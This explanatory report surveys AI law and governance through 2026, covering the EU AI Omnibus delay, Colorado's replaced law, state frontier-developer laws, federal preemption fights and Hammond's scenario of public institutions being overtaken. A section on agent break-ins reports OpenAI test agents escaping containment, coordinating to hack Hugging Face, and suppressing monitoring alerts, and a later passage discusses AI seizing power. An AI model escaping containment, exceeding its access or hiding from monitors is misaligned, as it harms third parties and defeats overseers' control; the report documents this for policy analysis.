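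ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. A chatbot that can write software and give medical advice has no single use to classify, so legislators added duties for general-purpose models themselves. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes this as a major last-minute revision. Developers must document how they trained a model, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents.

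The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026.

### The amendment of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply.

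| Provision | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |
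| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow to comply, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would check whether companies complied.

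For some high-risk systems, the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. A supplier that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. This could exempt a stable product for years, though software that changes often would soon lose the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

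The amendment also reduced some duties permanently. AI in machinery now falls mainly under separate machinery rules, and companies that previously had to ensure their employees' AI literacy now need only support it. But it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more power over products that a developer builds on its own models. The office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

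The duties for general-purpose models are now the most active part of the act. The law firm Steptoe stresses that the amendment did not suspend them, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the act's general start date did not change. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

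The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about that year's security incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has not yet fined a developer under these powers or taken a model off the market.

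The office's unit for evaluating models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has far fewer companies to watch than Britain's first factory inspectors had mills, but each company knows much more about its models than the office does. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

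### How critics and defenders read the delay

In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European rights groups argue that if legislators reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". They also object that the Commission made no proper impact assessment. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, warns that people will face risky systems without the promised protection for several more years. It welcomes the new ban on sexual images, which followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok.

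Defenders of the delay think it will make the law work better. The Council of member governments, in a statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, said the change would give companies legal certainty and make Europe more competitive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the amendment, but unlike the rights groups, she thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only buy time.

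The practical case for a delay was strong by the summer of 2026, because companies could not follow standards that did not exist. But the rights groups have a good point that a company expecting another postponement has little reason to prepare. If few companies are ready in late 2027, the case for postponing again will look just as strong. The Commission could reduce that risk by making sure the standards come out well before December 2027.

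The EU passed the AI Omnibus through its ordinary legislative procedure, as it did when it loosened its rules on gene-edited plants, which is some evidence of a regulatory settlement. But the gene-editing law revised a system that had operated for decades, while the AI Omnibus postponed duties that nobody had yet tried to follow.

The pacing problem explains less of the delay than one might expect. The postponed high-risk duties include those for hiring software and credit scoring, which were already familiar when the Commission drafted the act. The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added hurriedly to deal with a new technology, started on time. One reason for the difference is that model developers could rely on a code of practice that experts wrote in about a year, while the high-risk duties depended on a slower process for setting formal standards.

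### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at a school. The law required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required a yearly impact assessment. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists risk-management programmes among the other duties.

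Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision, so in August 2025 they postponed the act to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the law in federal court, and the Trump administration issued an executive order against state AI laws. The state's attorney general promised not to enforce the original law in summer 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

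Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law requires a company to tell people when it uses automated technology to influence an important decision about them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

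Colorado's SB 189 drops the old law's risk-management programmes and impact assessments, two of its most burdensome requirements according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). This moves much of the work of finding discrimination from companies to the people who suffer it. An applicant can ask for a review of their own rejection but cannot see whether the system rejects a whole group too often. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new law sets out how courts should divide the blame between a developer and its customer.

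Policy feedback helps explain why the first law was easy to replace. Businesses could estimate their costs in advance and organise against the law. The people who would have benefited had received nothing yet, and most of them did not know that an algorithm had assessed them. A long delay before a law takes effect, like Dickinson and Frazier's sunrise clause, also gives opponents time to campaign while the law has few defenders. The high-risk part of the EU AI Act has the same weakness.

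The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The near-unanimous votes suggest that the new law has more support than the old one, but much of that support may come from people who mainly wanted to repeal the 2024 act.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

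A different type of state law has been more stable. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, its stricter predecessor. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2027, they must also publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1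 million.

The Illinois law also starts in January 2027 and is similar, except that it adds audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028.

These laws are much less demanding than Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under California's present law, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and must publish that decision and abide by it.

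### Federal orders and attempts at preemption

President Joe Biden issued the first major federal rules on AI in an executive order in October 2023. Developers had to notify the government if they were training a model using more than a set amount of computing power. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Hadfield notes that the order did not specify which tests to run. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He did not need a vote in Congress because presidents can cancel their predecessors' executive orders.

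The federal dispute then turned to whether states should regulate AI at all. By mid-2025, state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. An attempt to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the one Trump signed in December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

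In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years but let states regulate how models are used. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

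Critics objected that preemption would stop states from responding to new dangers. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Another safety group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A few days before the draft appeared, Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, although his administration had ended compulsory reporting for such models in 2025.

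Congress passed no major AI law before the November 2026 elections. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that only a weak measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the vote.

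Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will force a compromise on light rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. A federal standard would probably need support from both parties, and the June draft and the Senate talks suggest that some members of each would consider one.

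### How long AI laws have lasted

| Instrument | Signed or in force | First major change | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | May 2024 | Postponed, August 2025; replaced, May 2026 | 15 to the delay, 24 to the replacement |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | High-risk duties postponed, July 2026 | 24 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | None so far | At least 14 |
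| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | None since the changes agreed at signing | At least 11 |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | July 2026 | None so far | At least 4 |

The three older instruments lasted 18 months on average before their first major change. This average can't be taken as the typical lifespan of an AI law, because it leaves out every law that has not changed yet. Statisticians call the data on those laws censored, meaning that they show only how long each law has lasted so far.

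A simple correction is to add up the months each of the six instruments has gone without a major change, about 83 in total, and divide by the three changes. That gives one change every 28 months. But with only three changes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 10 months to about 11 years. Even this range assumes that a law is equally likely to change in any month and that the changes were independent of one another.

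Neither assumption is realistic. A law may be most likely to be changed just before it takes effect, when companies first face the costs, and the Colorado and EU changes fit that pattern. The changes also had related causes, since a new American administration and worries about competitiveness affected several laws at once. In the table, a revocation and a delay also count the same, although the EU kept most of its act.

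How durable AI law looks also depends on which laws are included, because reversals attract more attention than rules that stay in force. Hadfield describes the EU's data protection regulation as perhaps the first regulation of AI, because it gave people subject to automated decisions a right to information about the logic involved. That right has applied since May 2018. China has also required companies to register algorithms and chatbots. Including older or foreign rules like these would make AI law look more durable.

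### Are the frontier laws an early settlement?

The main evidence for an early settlement is that states with different politics and procedures have chosen similar duties, which federal legislators from both parties then copied. The June draft uses New York's revenue threshold of $500 million and, much like California's law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks and report incidents. A company that complies in one place has already done much of what the others require, so it would gain little from repeal in a single state.

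Most of the remaining dispute is about whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. The state laws could still be overturned as a result, but the June draft would pair preemption with similar federal duties. American steamboat inspection moved from state to federal law in a similar way.

The laws may also have been easy to agree on because they require little. Frontier developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the states mostly made an existing practice compulsory. Companies would have much more reason to fight a regulator that tried to block the sale of a profitable model. The steamboat act of 1838, which also demanded little, lasted 14 years. The audits in Illinois will be a better test of the agreement, particularly if an auditor finds that a developer has broken its own framework.

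The security incidents of 2026 happened while California's law was in force. Incidents like these could produce stricter rules, as explosions did for steamboats, so the frontier laws are better described as a shared starting point than as a settlement. Disclosure and incident reports will probably last in some form, because hardly anyone is campaigning against them in principle, but developers still decide almost entirely for themselves how much risk to accept.

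### Company commitments

The frameworks began as voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed at the White House to test their models before release and to share information about risks. That September Anthropic published a more specific policy, promising to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safety measures improved.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, after 29 months. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The company's argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, so the commitment was always least reliable when keeping it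 would have hurt the company most.

California's law was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but did not prevent it. The law allows a developer to weaken its own promises. However, a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and give its reasons, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly.

Unlike the geneticists, AI companies have no funder that holds them to their rules. They answer to investors and customers, who may punish a long delay as well as a lapse in safety. Airlines solved a similar problem by asking for rules that would also bind their competitors.

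### Hadfield's registries and private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks legislators have focused too much on the content of AI rules. Models change so fast, and companies keep so much knowledge private, that governments cannot say in detail what a developer should do. She wants legislators to build institutions that can write and revise rules. The AI Act's missing standards support her argument, because legislators left much of the detail to private standards bodies.

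In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, the data it was trained on, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. A model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and commercial customers could no longer legally use the model.

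Hadfield would also register AI agents, systems that can carry out a plan with little supervision. Someone who signs a contract with an agent, or suffers a loss because of one, needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to register a name and an address for legal papers, and a register of agents would link each one to a responsible person or business. She thinks agents might eventually need to own assets and be sued in their own right, like corporations.

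Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would set a required outcome, such as self-driving cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. It would then license competing private regulators to work out the technical requirements. Each AI company would choose one and follow its rules, and the government would check that the regulators' methods achieved the outcome. Private regulators could pay for technical staff whom governments struggle to hire, and they could change a test without waiting for a new statute.

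The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a similar conflict of interest. Hadfield relies on government licensing to prevent lenient regulation, which should work where the outcome is easy to measure, as with car accidents. It is harder to see how licensing would work for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Hadfield says there is no established science for measuring such risks, and a government that cannot write a good test for them may also be unable to tell whether a regulator's test is good.

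The registers look more practical because they require much less knowledge. They would be easiest to enforce for models that companies run on their own servers, since people could keep using downloaded copies in private. Their flexibility also makes them easier to reverse, as happened repeatedly with the FCC's broadband rules. An AI register would need some protection from such reversals, perhaps a published procedure for changing its thresholds like the one NIH used for genetic engineering.

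### The five questions for AI law

| | EU AI Act | Colorado | US federal policy | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | Over four years from the proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | None yet; the replacement starts in January 2027 | 11 months from ChatGPT to the 2023 order | About three years from ChatGPT to the start of California's law |
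| How long did they last? | 28 months so far, with one major amendment | The 2024 act never took effect | 15 months | 11 months in force so far in California |
| What held them in place? | The need for Parliament and most governments to agree on any change | Very little, because nobody had benefited yet | The president's support | Modest costs, similar duties elsewhere and failed attempts at preemption |
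| What changed or broke them? | Late standards and worries about competitiveness | Business opposition, a lawsuit and federal pressure | A change of president | Nothing yet, though Congress could override them |
| Did they do their job? | Too early to say; enforcement against model developers began in August 2026 | The 2024 act did not | Unclear, because the order was so brief | Too early to say; they require disclosure but set no limit on risk |

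## Scenario: public institutions fall behind and private ones take over

The AI laws of 2023 to 2026 will work only if public agencies can enforce them. The economist Samuel Hammond doubts that American agencies will keep that ability. His three-part series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes how AI could overwhelm the government over about twenty years, until companies, insurers and private cities do much of the regulating. Hammond does not want this to happen, but he calls it the default path because he expects it if government hardly changes.

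### How the scenario unfolds

Hammond starts by imagining cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. People could get used to them, line their homes with lead, or ask the state to ban the glasses and search for them. A voluntary agreement not to use them would fail, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. He thinks AI resembles the glasses because it can already identify people by their walk or work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

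Hammond explains why this would change government in the part that the Foundation for American Innovation published in late August 2023. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because it costs money to find suppliers, bargain with them and check their work. When these transaction costs are high, doing the job in-house is cheaper. Hammond applies the same reasoning to states. In theory, a factory's neighbours could negotiate with it over smoke, but with thousands of neighbours it is cheaper for a government to tax the smoke. If AI could find the parties, strike the bargains and monitor them for almost nothing, people would need government for fewer things.

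Cheap monitoring could also make the state stronger. Hammond cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century as railways and telegraphs let politicians supervise distant officials. He still expects liberal governments to fall behind, because companies adopt AI faster and constitutional rights restrain the state more than they restrain private bodies. For example, if software could reliably detect lies from a person's face, the government could not force a suspect to take the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a video of an employee and probably get away with it.

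The Foundation for American Innovation published the timeline in September 2023. In it, AI learns most office jobs around 2030 by watching people do them, and the government requires safety tests for the most powerful models. In the early 2030s, government agencies can no longer keep up. AI-written lawsuits flood the courts, tax software makes returns too complicated to audit, and patients buy drugs on grey markets because the FDA cannot review them all. Businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators who use AI judges. Consumers come to trust continuous checks of food and workplaces by insurers and platforms more than occasional federal inspections. Later that decade, families leave the public schools, and neighbourhoods buy drones and share cameras that recognise burglars.

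In the 2040s some cities reorganise themselves as companies and put checkpoints on the roads. The AI safety rules also break down, because computers powerful enough to train dangerous models become so common that the government can no longer supervise everyone who has one. The companies that run the networks decide which AI systems may connect. The story ends around 2045 in a free city in California, where engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence and nobody can stop them. Hammond argues that early AI could do lasting harm without killing anyone if it destroyed the institutions that people would need later.

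He has kept to the main idea since. In an interview with Forethought, he compared the flood of AI-written claims to a denial-of-service attack, in which so many requests reach a website that it stops working. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives equal attention to the opposite danger, a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control everyone.

### The printing press

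Hammond's main historical evidence is the printing press. He argues that it let English dissenters spread their views and find one another, and that this led to a civil war and the execution of a king. He expects cheap AI to be at least as destabilising.

Historians disagree about how much of Europe's upheaval the printing press explains. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case for its importance in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), arguing that large numbers of identical copies let scholars compare and correct texts, and made Martin Luther's protest much harder to suppress than earlier heresies. The economist Jared Rubin later found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were full of errors and piracy, and that readers learned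 to trust them only after printers, booksellers and officials had found ways to vouch for them. China had printed books centuries before Europe did, without a comparable upheaval.

The English Civil War is a particularly weak example. The press was about two hundred years old when the war began in 1642. Conrad Russell and other historians give more weight to religion, the king's shortage of money and the difficulty of ruling England, Scotland and Ireland together. The boom in pamphlets came mostly after royal censorship collapsed in 1641, so it was partly a result of the crisis. Hammond dates the collapse to 1643, but that was the year Parliament brought licensing back.

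Using the analogy to predict what AI will do to the state is also a problem, because Hammond himself says printing eventually helped build strong central governments, whereas he expects AI to break one up. The analogy supports the claim that a cheap information technology can contribute to turmoil, but the case that private institutions will take over depends entirely on his argument about transaction costs.

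### The forecasts for 2024 to 2027

Hammond made several predictions for the years up to 2027, so most of that period is over.

| Forecast | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The vast majority of internet content is synthetic | Not shown. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles |
| News media and Hollywood are the first to fight AI | Largely right, though Hollywood's writers were already on strike when he wrote. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and Disney sued the image company Midjourney in 2025 |
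| Businesses use language models for paperwork, data collection and compliance | Right |
| The economic effect resembles the downsizing of the late 1990s | Unclear. Some employers blame AI for job cuts, but they may prefer that explanation to weak sales |
| AI agents leak onto the internet and spread clever malware | Half right: agents escaped and broke into other systems, but did not spread like a worm |
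| Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications | Mostly wrong. They subsidise data centres and restrict chip exports, but private companies own most of the computing power |
| Open platforms restrict access to keep out bots | Right, though Reddit and Twitter had started before he wrote |
| Discussion moves to secure channels that verify users as human | Mostly wrong. Identity checks have spread, but largely because governments demanded proof of age |
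| Science starts to accelerate | Right in mathematics at least: in 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that had stood for 80 years |

He also predicted that shared narratives would break down and that society would feel harder to understand, which is too vague to check.

This is a respectable record for 2023. But the forecasts he got right are mostly about technology and business, and he did worse on what governments would do. His central prediction, that private bodies will replace public regulators, concerns the 2030s, so his successes so far are little evidence for it.

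### Break-ins by AI agents and California's lawsuit

Hammond compared the malware he expected with the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student. In November 1988 it copied itself from machine to machine and disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet.

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. OpenAI had reduced some of the agents' safeguards and was testing them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way online and attacked Hugging Face to get information about their test. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that independent investigators found about 1,200 agents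 exchanging messages on a shared board, with 70,000 messages in one week. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face took days to detect it, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its agents were responsible. Anthropic had by then disclosed three break-ins by its models, and its review in September counted four.

These agents did not copy themselves from one victim to the next, as a worm does, but AI worms may not be far off. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which an AI worm exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week without human help. In October Anthropic reported on a program that could split itself among 15 Android TV boxes, and thought AI worms were "months away" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Worms*). Hammond's forecast could still come true before the end of 2027.

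California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profit from them.

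California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

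The lawsuit is some evidence against Hammond. A state government acted within four months and did not need a new law. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. But a remedy may take much longer. A California case against makers of lead paint, also for public nuisance, began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019.

Private organisations also did most of the early work. Hugging Face found the intrusion, independent research groups investigated it, and Bonta's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI published about itself. Hammond worries about this kind of dependence, although the FAA has relied on manufacturers for decades and they have not replaced it.

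The complaint also casts doubt on his forecast that the largest models would prove "eminently controllable" between 2028 and 2031. Bonta notes that OpenAI found AI agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts, and that its research found more capable models harder to supervise. If that trend continues, safety rules could come under strain long before cheap computing makes them unworkable.

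### Ride-hailing in New York

Hammond uses the taxi trade as a small-scale example of private regulation. Cities used to license taxis and set their fares. Then Uber and Lyft matched drivers with passengers through phone apps and used customer ratings to maintain quality. He writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, which moved control of the market from a public commission to competing platforms.

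Taxis' share of trips did fall, but more slowly than he claims. According to the city's trip records, taxis made about 14 million trips in January 2015 and Uber made about 2 million, so taxis had nearly 90 per cent. Five years later they had about a quarter. Their share did not fall to a tenth until January 2021, during the pandemic, and by early 2025 it had recovered to around 15 per cent.

The commission kept more control than Hammond suggests. Uber's drivers and cars in New York needed commission licences from the start, but the platforms were not bound by the official taxi fare or the limit of roughly 13,600 taxi permits. The price of a permit had passed $1 million by 2014 and fell below $200,000 within a few years, which ruined many drivers who had borrowed to buy one.

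In August 2018, seven years after Uber arrived, New York City stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. It has kept a limit, with exceptions such as wheelchair-accessible vehicles. From February 2019 it also required the platforms to pay drivers at least $17.22 an hour after expenses. The pay formula raises the rate for each trip when drivers spend more of their time waiting for passengers. Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times, and the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission tightened the rules again in 2025.

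The pay rule depended on detailed trip records that the platforms had to give the city. Easier monitoring therefore helped the public regulator, as the telegraph had helped Congress supervise its officials. But New York is not typical. Most American states passed lighter rules that the platforms had lobbied for, and many stopped cities from adding their own. New York shows that a determined government can regain control of a market after a new technology has transformed it, but doing so took seven years even though everyone could see the service on the streets.

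### Three related accounts

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies could stop serving people as people become less useful to them. These institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could replace people in these roles, voters might keep their rights but lose the leverage that made institutions respect those rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a state that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens because it does not need their taxes. A government that neglected people for this reason could still be efficient, unlike the agencies Hammond describes.

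This account would be weaker if people kept their influence after their labour lost its value. Retired Americans are an encouraging example, since they have defended Social Security very successfully. But other people's work still pays for retirees' pensions, so they are only a partial test.

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that public institutions could fall behind because of the way different harms interact. AI might bring more cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and dangerous weapons, and their combined damage could be much greater than the sum of their separate effects, mainly because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Inequality causes unrest, and repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. The rich can protect themselves and so have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder to agree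 on what is wrong.

Bales describes three ways this scenario could end in permanent catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power, or competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is in control. A weakened society could also fail to resist an AI that tried to seize power. He assumes no single actor dominates at the start and change is slow enough for people to follow, so his argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He calls the pathways speculative and deliberately considers only how things could go badly.

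Bales acknowledges that one harm can also prompt a response that reduces others. The Hugging Face attack may be an example, if it leads to better containment before agents can do more damage. If this kept happening, his model would look weaker. It would also count against Hammond's view, especially if agencies used AI to clear their backlogs instead of being overwhelmed by them.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic about the overall outcome. But in a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will most likely be a "hot mess" with no single event to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which grew out of several structural problems and one trigger, although none of the countries involved had intended a four-year world war.

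In Barak's example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and closes new models to the public. Only laboratories and the security services can use the best systems. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Public institutions play a more active role in Barak's account than in Hammond's, because they make matters worse by swinging between rapid deployment and severe restriction.

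The idea is hard to test because Barak defines it as a mixture of everything else. It would lose support if a disaster had one clear cause, such as a single engineered virus, or if governments responded to several shocks with steady policies. Some steps in his example are easier to check. In 2026, AI models inside a company did act on the outside world without permission, but the American government has not closed all new models to the public.

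### Will democracies respond in time?

Barak also gives the main reply to scenarios of this kind, which is that a democratic government will have to respond if AI hurts most voters economically. The best precedent is the New Deal. Within six years of the 1929 crash, Congress had created deposit insurance, a securities regulator, unemployment insurance and public pensions. Hammond expects some of these institutions to break down. Congress moved faster in 2020, when it approved about $2 trillion of Covid relief within weeks.

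Other cases are less reassuring. The Depression also helped to destroy German democracy. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated roughly two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, according to the economist David Autor and colleagues, but the federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade stayed small. During Engels' pause, British workers waited decades for their wages to catch up, though most of them could not vote. Democracies seem to respond much better to harm that is sudden and widespread than to harm that spreads slowly or falls on a few regions. Barak similarly contrasts the quick reaction to Covid with the slow one to climate change, and he does not know which of the two AI will resemble.

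The government would also have to pay for a response. Barak argues in Windows on Theory that any massive economic effect of AI will come with enough growth to expand the safety net. Hammond expects tax revenue to fall, because income will move from wages, which are easy to tax, to capital, which owners can shelter with the help of AI accountants. Congress could prevent this by changing the tax code, but it would have to act while those owners were becoming richer and more influential. Barak's argument is therefore more convincing if the economic harm comes early, while most voters still earn wages and the government can still tax them.

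## Scenario: AI advances faster than governments can restrict it

Barak's argument depends on voters and legislators having time to react. In Hammond's scenario, they have about twenty years, during which public agencies gradually fall behind. In a second group of scenarios, they have a few years, or only months. Governments may be competent and willing to act, but by the time they pass a law, AI has changed so much that the law no longer restricts anything dangerous.

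### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have made a different and much riskier choice if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

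AI would speed up technical progress, but people would still think and hold elections at the old speed. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technical progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

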